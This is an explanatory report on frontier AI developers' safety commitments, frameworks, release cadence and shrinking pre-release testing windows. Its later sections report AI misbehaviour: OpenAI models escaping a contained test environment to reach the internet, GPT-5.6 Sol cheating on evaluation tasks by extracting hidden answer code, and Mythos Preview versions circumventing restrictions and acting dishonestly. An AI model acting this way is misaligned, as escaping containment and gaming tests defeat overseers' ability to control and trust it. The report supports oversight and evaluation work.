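# Product strategy, release pace and lapses in AI developers' safety commitments

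## What developers promised and what counts as a lapse

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable are called frontier models. The abilities that make them useful could also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. No American regulator had to approve the models before they reached a mass market in 2022 and 2023, and governments asked developers for promises instead. Since 2023 most large developers have said publicly that they will test their strongest models before release, put safeguards around dangerous abilities and publish what they find.

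A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about testing, safeguards or reporting, whether the developer makes it alone, with other firms or to a government. A release occurs when people outside the developer can first use a new or changed model, even if the developer calls it a "preview" or an "experiment". A lapse is a failure to keep a commitment in full and on time. If the developer disputes the lapse, this report calls it an alleged lapse.

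Critics have pointed to several lapses, and many suspect a commercial cause, because firms that release new models every few weeks or compete for consumers may have less time and patience for safety work. Judging whether they are right first requires knowing what the firms promised, and those promises are worded more loosely than press coverage of broken promises tends to suggest.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

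In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Two matter most at release. One is a promise to put every major public release within scope through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The testers should give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the model's use of tools, its capacity to copy itself, and bias.

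The other is a promise to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the report should contain:

- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible
- limitations in performance that affect where people should use the model
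- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of the adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

The document sets no deadline for the report. Most critics read it as a promise to publish at release, which is the natural reading, but a company that publishes a month later can still say it kept the promise as written. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish before or at the same time as they deploy, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

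The scope of the commitments causes more trouble. The July 2023 text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as that frontier. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. A firm in third place that releases its strongest model yet must therefore issue a report under the September wording but not under the July wording. Neither version covers a small, cheap model that is less powerful than its maker's best.

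The second major agreement came on 21 May 2024, at an AI safety summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The agreement, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In paragraph I, signatories commit to assess a frontier model's risks before they deploy it, and to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". In paragraph IV, they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set in advance. In paragraph VII, they promise to be publicly transparent about all of this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial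 information out of proportion to the benefit.

In Paragraph VIII, signatories promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A firm that invited nobody can keep this promise by saying so, though readers easily assume that the paragraph requires outside testing. Staying silent breaks the promise even if the firm invited several testers, and such silence is the substance of the campaign group PauseAI's complaint in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The duty to use outside testers comes from the White House text and from the Seoul preamble, where the signatories affirm external red-teaming and public reporting as current best practice.

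The Seoul definition of frontier AI is also wider than the first White House one because it covers models that match the most advanced systems as well as those that exceed them.

Neither agreement provided for anyone to check compliance. Wang and colleagues tried to do this for the White House commitments by turning them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searching the public record of all 16 eventual signatories up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The scores measure what companies disclose, and only indirectly what they do, because a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence from the company. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any.

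The same study found that the White House asked companies in very different businesses to make identical promises, some of which fitted badly. Eleven of the 16 firms scored zero on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, but some of those firms hardly develop models. Fourteen received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate them. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's business. If so, part of any gap between firms reflects which companies the drafters had in mind.

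### Safety frameworks and system cards

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of them, the developer sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and commits to particular safeguards once a model crosses one. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions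 for halting a deployment, and nine specify when or how often the developer will test.

Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were missing from METR's list in December 2025, about ten months after the deadline. This suggests that the first lapses under the Seoul agreement did not involve a model release.

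A published framework can still be hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what the documents say, which may differ from what the firms do. For judging lapses, the paper's findings about wording are more useful than its scores. Developers write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and they define thresholds with words like "severe" that nobody can measure, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a developer has kept such a commitment.

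Developers also publish cards with their models. A model card reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, and a system card also covers the safeguards around the model. The idea comes from a 2019 research paper that based it on warning labels for food and electronics, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). Developers write their own cards and no independent auditor has to sign them, but they are still the main evidence that outsiders have. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in March 2025, the newsletter Transformer objected that nobody outside the company could know whether Google had run any safety evaluations.

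A developer states in its safety framework what it will do and reports in its system cards what it did, so outsiders look for lapses by comparing the two. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework under which it would assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of human control, and assign it a tier from one to three in each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the system cards of three later releases, the last of them GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI says it is confident that it has complied. It had published evaluations of the models under an older framework, the one with the "High" threshold, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the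 cards, but the cards don't show whether OpenAI assigned them internally, so this remains an alleged lapse.

The dispute matters legally because some jurisdictions attach duties to these documents. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), California has done so since January 2026, the European Union does so through the code of practice under its AI Act, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027.

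### Six kinds of lapse

Lapses differ in what went wrong and in how easily anyone can see it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of lapse | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Report missing | A developer opens its strongest model to all subscribers in March and has published no card by December. |
| Report late | The card appears five weeks after the public could first use the model. |
| Report too thin | The card gives benchmark scores and omits the biological-weapons tests that the framework said it would cover. |
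| Tests done on a different version | The card describes tests on an April version, and the developer releases one that it trained further in May. |
| Required safeguard not in place | A model reaches the level at which the framework demands a filter on weapons questions, and goes on sale without the filter. |
| Deployed model changed without notice | A developer that promised to announce changes makes its chatbot more flattering overnight and tells nobody. |

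It is easy to check whether a report is missing or late, but deciding whether it is too thin takes judgement. In the White House study, two researchers separately scored each item using written criteria, and they agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores before discussion. Readers without a rubric will probably agree less often. The remaining kinds of lapse are even harder to detect, because an outsider needs inside information, a leak or independent testing to learn that the tested model was an earlier version or that a filter was off. Public lists of lapses therefore probably overrepresent reporting failures.

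A change to a deployed model is a lapse only if some promise covers it. The White House text refers to significant new public releases, and a developer can argue that an adjustment to an existing product is neither new nor significant. Anyone alleging a lapse would then have to point to the developer's own framework or another of its statements.

### Incidents, and rules that changed first

A lapse is different from a harmful incident, and either can happen without the other. A developer may skip its report on a model that never hurts anyone. Another may run every test it promised, publish everything on time and still see criminals use its model in a way the tests didn't anticipate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. That was a serious incident whether or not it broke a commitment.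 California's law also treats the two separately. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists penalties for a developer that fails to follow its own framework separately from the system for reporting critical safety incidents. The distinction matters when comparing firms, because the number of incidents reflects how many people use a model and for what much more than whether its developer kept its commitments.

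Rewriting a commitment before a release could break it is different from breaking it. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a later outside review reached a similar conclusion about the leading companies. The Seoul agreement lets signatories change their approach as the science develops, provided that they say so publicly and give reasons, so a change is a lapse only if it is made silently. California now has a similar rule. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a developer must post any material change to its framework within 30 days and briefly justify it.

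If two firms release equally dangerous models after equally little testing, only the one whose stricter rule is still in force has lapsed. xAI and Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so critics cannot hold them to the White House wording. A firm can therefore reduce its count of lapses either by improving its conduct or by promising less.

### Four explanations

One developer may have more known lapses than another because its promises cover more releases (*N*), because it has a higher chance of a lapse at each release (*p*), or because its lapses are more likely to become publicly known (*d*). The expected number of releases with a known lapse is roughly *N* × *p* × *d*. If every lapse becomes known, a developer with 20 covered releases and a 5% chance of a lapse at each should expect one. An equally careful developer with four covered releases should expect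 0.2, a fifth as many.

According to the pace explanation, frequent release also raises *p* itself, because testers get less time with each model, staff have less time to write reports, and rivals' launch dates put pressure on both testing and reporting. If this is right, the same firm should lapse at a larger share of its releases when it speeds up.

The product-type explanation attributes lapses to what a firm sells. Firms with consumer chatbots benefit from constantly adjusting them to keep users engaged, while business customers may ask for stable versions and documentation. A developer that publishes its model weights has to do the safety work before release because it cannot recall the weights afterwards. If this explanation is right, firms with the same kind of product should show similar lapses even when they release at different speeds.

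Scrutiny affects *d*. Journalists, watchdog groups and researchers pay most attention to a few famous companies, and a firm that publishes a detailed framework and long cards gives them more to check. Known lapses would then cluster at the most visible and open developers, regardless of how often other developers lapse.

Finally, firm culture covers what leaders reward, who can stop a launch, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks gave no role to internal audit, and that most did not describe a senior executive in charge of risk. In other high-risk industries, internal audit and risk executives help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. If culture is the main cause of lapses, a firm's record of keeping its commitments should change with its leadership or internal controls, but stay much the same when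 its release pace or products change.

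## How often each developer releases models, and how to count

Testing the pace explanation requires measuring release cadence, which is how often a developer releases models. Cadence can be expressed as releases per year or as the median number of days between releases. The yearly count is relevant to *N*, the number of occasions on which a firm could lapse, and the gap in days is relevant to *p*, the chance of a lapse at each release. Both measures depend on what counts as a release. In 2026, for example, Google was slow under one definition and fast under another.

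### Counting flagships

A flagship is a developer's most capable model at a given time. ARK Investment, an American asset manager, calculated median gaps between major releases from data that the testing company Artificial Analysis collected up to 28 April 2026.

| Developer | Median gap, 2023 | Median gap, early 2026 | Gaps behind the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 170.5 days | 49 days | probably 3 |
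| Anthropic | 126 days | 71.5 days | 2 |
| Google | 210 days | 93 days | 1 |
| xAI | no figure | about 135 days | unclear |
| Meta | no figure | 368 days | 1 |

The last column is a reconstruction from public release dates. Anthropic's 71.5 days is the midpoint of two gaps between Opus releases, 73 and 70 days, based on dates in the wiki page *Anthropic's large language models* (systems-analysis.ru). Google's 93 days is exactly the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the changelog for its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Meta's figure fits the gap between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark was Meta's first major model since it reorganised its AI work, according to the law firm Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). The 2023 medians appear to be based on one gap for Google and two each for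 OpenAI and Anthropic.

With samples this small, moving one launch by a month changes the result. The matching dates also suggest that ARK left out most of what Anthropic released. Between January and April 2026, Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, and Claude Mythos Preview, which only invited customers could use. Including them cuts the median gap between Anthropic's releases from 71.5 days to 30.5.

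Other counts of flagship models also show that the pace rose after 2023. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted 13 major releases at Anthropic from the start of 2023 to June 2026, 11 at OpenAI, eight at Google, seven at Meta and five at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. The analysis counts no Meta releases in the last four quarters, so it must have missed or excluded Muse Spark.

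ARK put the median gap between releases across the industry at 11 days, far below that of any single firm, because the industry figure combines several firms' releases. A developer that releases every 49 days averages 1/49 of a release per day, and the rates of the five firms in the table sum to about 0.055 per day, or one release every 18 days on average. If launches fall at random, the median gap is only about 0.69 times the average, because a few long pauses raise the average. That gives 12.5 days, and including releases by Chinese and smaller developers would shorten it further.

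Segreto's *The Release Clock* shows the same effect with counts. Seven developers made 24 flagship releases in 2025. These came 14 days apart on average, but each developer averaged only about one every 15 weeks. The industry-wide gap shows how often journalists and outside researchers face a new model, though it is weak evidence of how long any developer's own testers had.

### Derivatives, modes, previews and live changes

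Most releases aren't flagships. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* covers 223 language-model releases by ten developers from 2018 to July 2026, with the yearly total rising from 21 in 2023 to 84 in 2025. Only 27 of the 223 models took the outright lead on benchmarks. Many of the others are derivative models, meaning smaller, faster, specialised or updated versions of a model already released. For example, Google based Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

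Researchers who study AI progress often exclude minor variants. Epoch AI, a research institute, excludes them from one of its datasets, and in another it adjusts for more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster than it is. Excluding variants is harder to defend when studying safety commitments, because some variants have dangerous abilities and developers test them. Anthropic wrote a full system card for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, although the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

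Modes are harder to classify. Deep Think is a setting in which Gemini spends much longer reasoning before it answers. Google gave it a separate card in 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports a score of 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, compared with 21.6% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Switching on a mode can therefore change a model's abilities more than many new versions do. The next version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, has no separate entry in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards. DeepLearning.AI's article *Gemini Takes the Lead* describes it as a specialised reasoning mode and attributes a later improvement in its performance to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting cards would therefore give one release for the first version and none for the second, though both are much the same kind of product.

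A tally of releases can count a preview model twice or miss it entirely. Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a preview in March 2026 and declared it "generally available" in May, so a tally that counts both announcements includes it twice. Gemini 3 Pro launched as a preview in November 2025 and was still one when Google withdrew it from the API in March 2026. A tally of generally available models would omit it, though outside developers had used it for almost four months. If a model counts as released when outsiders can first use it, the tally includes each of these models once.

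A chatbot can also change without a launch that its users would notice. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Gemini 4 Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app about five weeks after Argon's general release. Since 8 October, Google has also sent business customers' requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, 56 days after 3.7 Flash came out. It will do the same with Argon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. These switches change which model people are using without adding a new model to any list. Developers do not publish every smaller adjustment, so any count of these changes is a minimum.

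Even counting cards is an unreliable way to count releases. Google used one card for four audio models in September 2026, and Anthropic used one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Google's list also shows only one date for each card, and an update replaces the original publication date.

Which models to count depends on what the count is for. A count of how often a firm could have broken a promise should include every release the promise covers, which may not be all of the firm's releases. A count used to judge pressure on testers should include every model that needed testing, whatever the firm promised about it.

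### Google as slow and as fast

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June 2026. Shao (2026) reports in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the model was still unreleased in early September, partly because internal candidates improved too little on the smaller Flash models. Google released no new top-of-the-range model for 236 days, from Gemini 3.1 Pro in February to Argon on 13 October. It was clearly slower than OpenAI or Anthropic over those months.

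Google released Flash models 63, 23 and 20 days apart. It then released Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, all in the Gemini 4 family. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The general release dates in Google's API log for all four models fall within 36 days.

| What counts as a Google release | Period | Releases | Median gap |
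|---|---|---|---|
| New top model (3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon, 4 Carbon) | 18 Nov 2025 to 18 Nov 2026 | 4 | 93 days |
| Any general-purpose Gemini model | 18 Nov 2025 to 18 Nov 2026 | 13 | 28 days |
| Flash models, 3.5 to 3.8 | 19 May to 2 Sep 2026 | 4 | 23 days |
| Gemini 4 models | 13 Oct to 18 Nov 2026 | 4 | 6 days |

The table leaves out image, speech, video and robotics models, as well as Google's open-weight Gemma family. A wider count is much higher. Google's list had 27 cards dated between 1 January and 5 November 2026, and only eight were for general-purpose Gemini models.

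Counting by product name can also mislead. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* notes that Gemini 3.6 Flash consistently beat the older, more expensive 3.1 Pro on benchmarks, and by September Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's best-performing publicly available model. Counting only "Pro" models would give no flagship releases that summer, even though a new best model came out roughly every three weeks in August and September.

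### The other firms in late 2026

Anthropic released at least 15 models between 1 January and 18 November 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025. The wiki lists eight up to the end of June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds one in July, and three more appear in the model reports on Anthropic's transparency hub (2026). The remaining three are Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If each Fable and Mythos pair counts as one model, the total is lower but still well above the 2025 total.

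OpenAI's releases are harder to count because it updates existing models and issues addenda to earlier cards. *Model Cards*, a selection of 28 cards from nine developers by the research group Free Systems, includes five OpenAI flagships from February to September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had followed by mid-November. OpenAI is more active below the flagship level. In late November its *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent safety documents, none of them a full card for a new flagship. Three were addenda, and two concerned October updates to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

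The 368-day gap that ARK reported for Meta also became outdated soon after publication. The Free Systems selection includes two Meta models from August 2026 and one from September.

### Why the pace rose

Competition is the most visible cause of frequent releases. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, less than a week after an OpenAI release (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*). In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within a week (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect 'em all?*), and Meta's chief AI officer publicly mocked Google for falling behind. Launches this close together suggest that firms watch one another, but they are weak evidence. Segreto counted 23 flagship releases in the first half of 2026, about one every eight days, and at that rate some weeks will contain several by chance.

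Cost explains why most of the extra releases are smaller models or updates. Developers first train a large base model on a huge amount of text, then use post-training to improve its reasoning, coding or behaviour. They can repeat post-training on the same base for much less money than it takes to train a new one. Shao reports that Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several Google teams can try different improvements in parallel. In July, Pichai said that Google aimed to release Flash models almost monthly, while its next frontier model would need a much larger base (9to5Google, 2026). This would explain why Google's flagship has stalled while it has released many Flash models.

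Developers release more models when they sell them in several tiers. Since 2024 Anthropic has sold models in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and in 2026 it added a tier above them that includes Fable and Mythos. The new tier accounts for six of Anthropic's 15 models in 2026. Without it, the total would have risen only from seven to nine, so most of the apparent acceleration comes from having more products. Customers have reasons to want this variety. For example, Neon scored one point above Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability but cost about 17% less per task.

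The effect of AI-written code is less certain. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write software for training and evaluating the next Claude, according to SwiftAlerts, and OpenAI uses its coding agent in a similar way. Google credited long-running loops of AI agents with speeding up work on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model could help its makers finish the next one sooner. SwiftAlerts concedes that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern of releases.

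The pace may no longer be rising. The investor Tunguz found no upward trend in major developers' monthly releases since November 2025. But his count starts in an unusually busy month, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new flagships, which would make later growth look smaller. He also found that large jumps in the best available score came only about every three and a half months, which means that many of the releases in between were small steps.

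### Pace and main line of business

The table below lists each developer's release pace and main product. The release counts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are minimums. OpenAI and Anthropic released flagships at a similar rate in 2026 but have different businesses. OpenAI is best known for a consumer chatbot, while Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers spending at least $1 million a year by the spring, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026). Comparing the two could help separate the effect of pace from the effect of product. Open-weight developers are less useful for this comparison because DeepSeek, and Meta in its Llama years, combined open weights with slow flagship releases.

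| Developer | Median flagship gap, early 2026 | Flagships, 1 Jan to 18 Nov 2026 | Main line of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49 days | at least 6 | Consumer chatbot subscriptions, with large business sales |
| Anthropic | 71.5 days | at least 6 | Models and coding tools for businesses |
| Google | 93 days | 3 | Advertising and cloud services, with Gemini built into both consumer and business products |
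| xAI | about 135 days | at least 1 | Consumer chatbot linked to the social network X |
| Meta | 368 days | at least 3 | Advertising on social networks; open-weight models until Llama 4 |
| DeepSeek | no median; about 2 releases a year | at least 1 | Open-weight models and a low-priced API |

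## Whether faster release leaves less time for testing

OpenAI's median gap between flagship models fell from about 24 weeks in 2023 to seven weeks in early 2026. According to the pace explanation, a change like this leaves testers with less time for each model. That sounds obvious, but it depends on four premises:

1. A full safety evaluation takes a roughly fixed amount of calendar time.
2. Testing capacity (staff, computing power and access to the model) does not grow with the number of releases.
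3. Developers set launch dates by their product plans and rarely move them for unfinished tests.
4. Testers with less time run worse tests or write worse reports.

If any of these is false, a developer could release more often without testing less well.

### The arithmetic

If a full evaluation takes *T* weeks and a developer releases a model every *G* weeks on average, then an average of *T*/*G* evaluations are under way at once. With an eight-week evaluation, shortening the average gap between releases from 24 weeks to seven raises that number from 0.33 to 1.14.

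A team that can run one evaluation at a time can keep up with any load below 1. At a load of 0.33, it has two-thirds of its time free to build new tests. At 1.14, it receives eight weeks of work every seven weeks, and after a year it is more than seven weeks behind. To keep up, the developer must add about 14% to its testing capacity or cut the evaluation to seven weeks.

The eight-week figure is an assumption. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most outside evaluations. The table below uses both lengths and the release gaps from the previous section. The OpenAI gaps are medians of very few launches, so the results are rough.

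| Releases to evaluate | Gap | Load if *T* = 8 weeks | Load if *T* = 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagships, 2023 | 24 weeks | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI flagships, early 2026 | 7 weeks | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| All Anthropic models, 2026 | about 3 weeks | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Major releases by five developers, early 2026 | 18 days | 3.1 | 1.6 |

If each evaluation takes four weeks, one team could test all of OpenAI's flagship models with time to spare. The work exceeds one team's capacity when the team must also test smaller models, or when an outside group tries to cover several developers. As releases speed up, outside evaluators should therefore run short of time sooner than any one developer's own staff.

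Hiring more testers eases the workload but doesn't shorten the delay before launch, so a firm with plenty of testers can still have a strong commercial reason to shorten the test. Two teams could give every model eight weeks of testing, but each model would still launch eight weeks after it was finished. If a developer replaces its flagship every 24 weeks, that delay equals a third of the model's time as the newest product. If it does so every seven weeks, the successor finishes training before the model goes on sale.

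### Reported testing windows

The best-known report that testers were getting less time with AI models before release is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people from OpenAI and outside testing groups told the newspaper that they had "just days" for work that would normally get several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Testers also had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). When a journalist asked about the report a week later, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

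The story draws on eight sources from inside and outside the company, which is a good number for a story of this kind. But the sources were anonymous, and the six-month baseline comes from a single model.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints about the wider industry. Some testers said they now got days instead of weeks for testing. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on each group's use, so they ran out of access before finishing large tests.

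Developers and evaluators sometimes publish the length of a testing window, and these figures are more mixed. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, four months after the Financial Times report. Anthropic gave METR access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. Charnock and colleagues found shorter windows for two earlier Claude models, one of which went to Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

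| Model | Testers | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | six months | City AM |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | staff and outside groups | days | Jikguard |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | outside evaluators | one week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | four weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | a week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
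| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |

OpenAI's testing windows shrank between 2023 and 2025 as its releases became more frequent, which fits the idea that faster release leaves less time for testing. Anthropic's published windows roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, even though the company released more than twice as many models. Neither comparison is exact, because the testers and their tasks differ. Many windows are also unpublished. For example, METR (2026) lists the kinds of access OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for how long. UK AISI received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, so it had no time to test the model beforehand.

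### What takes the time

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks and standard attacks, which reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of a model's abilities. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build the software that lets it act as an agent, or repeat runs that failed. This work is hard to speed up because each step depends on the results of the previous one.

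Other parts of testing take a long time only because the developer restricts access. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 had 170 tasks, and METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text that it reads or writes) for each attempt. One attempt at every task could use about 5.4 billion tokens. If a developer capped use at a million tokens a minute, that would take almost four days, or more than two weeks if four groups shared the cap and each ran the full set. The developer could shorten the test by raising the cap, with no loss of quality. METR also found that allowing more than 5 million tokens per attempt improved the model's results only modestly, so a tester in a hurry could use that lower limit and save most of the time.

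People can sometimes work in parallel too. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, which two people could do in a week.

But evaluations may need more time as models improve. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these estimates robust and based its conclusions partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Evaluators have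 to review attempts carefully to separate honest solutions from cheating, and they need even longer to replace the broken tasks.

So *T* is not fixed. Developers can reduce it by improving access, while more capable models tend to increase it.

### Whether capacity keeps up

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine of the group's model evaluation reports for 2025 and two for 2026, while the number of new models rose. The list understates METR's work, since it omits the Mythos 5.1 assessment that Anthropic published. The drop is also partly due to METR moving some of its effort from single models to periodic reviews of how developers use AI internally, including one in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. METR still does not evaluate most releases, and it accepts no payment for this work, so more releases bring it no additional income.

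Tests are also becoming more expensive. Axios describes a plan for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. The chief executive of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said building the test responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

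With more computing power and better software, testers can run more routine tests. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the group released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. Hawk makes it easier to run a thousand tests at once, but people still have to decide what to test and what the results mean. Charnock and colleagues point to a similar shortage of staff time at developers, whose employees must arrange secure access and may not have time.

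Testing capacity has probably grown, but nobody has shown that it has grown as fast as releases have. The available evidence suggests that outside evaluators' capacity has not kept up.

### Who sets the launch date

Charnock and colleagues write that one benefit of short testing windows is that they make launch deadlines easier to meet, and they warn that longer windows could delay releases. City AM linked OpenAI's shorter testing to its race with Google, Meta and xAI. These accounts make it plausible that testing has to fit the launch date, but neither documents executives refusing testers' requests for more time.

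Companies do postpone launches, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Pro. If a company can delay a launch because a model is not good enough, it can also delay one to finish safety tests, so a short testing window reflects a decision about priorities.

Outside testers have little influence over that decision. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thought this explained both the short testing windows and the limited access. An evaluator who refuses to work within five days may be denied access next time.

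### What short tests miss

One person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. A test lasting days would presumably miss such capabilities, unless testers have since learned where to look.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a better-documented example. Before letting its own staff use the model widely as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. These included looking for attempts to steal the model's weights and replaying a week of real coding requests. The specialists found no coherent harmful goals, and Anthropic went ahead with the wider internal use. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use.

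Anthropic partly blamed the short testing window, because it encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures. It also cited two problems that a second day would not have solved. Its automated auditor had difficulty simulating the very long work sessions in which the worst behaviour occurs, and restricting the model to a small group reduced the variety of situations it encountered.

Rare behaviour is also hard to test for. Later monitoring found versions of the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and behaving in clearly dishonest ways in fewer than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, a tester needs about 3/*p* samples, where *p* is the event's frequency. That means at least 30,000 completions for the first kind of behaviour and 1.5 million for the second. Computers can produce many samples quickly, but the variety that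 comes from ordinary use takes time to accumulate.

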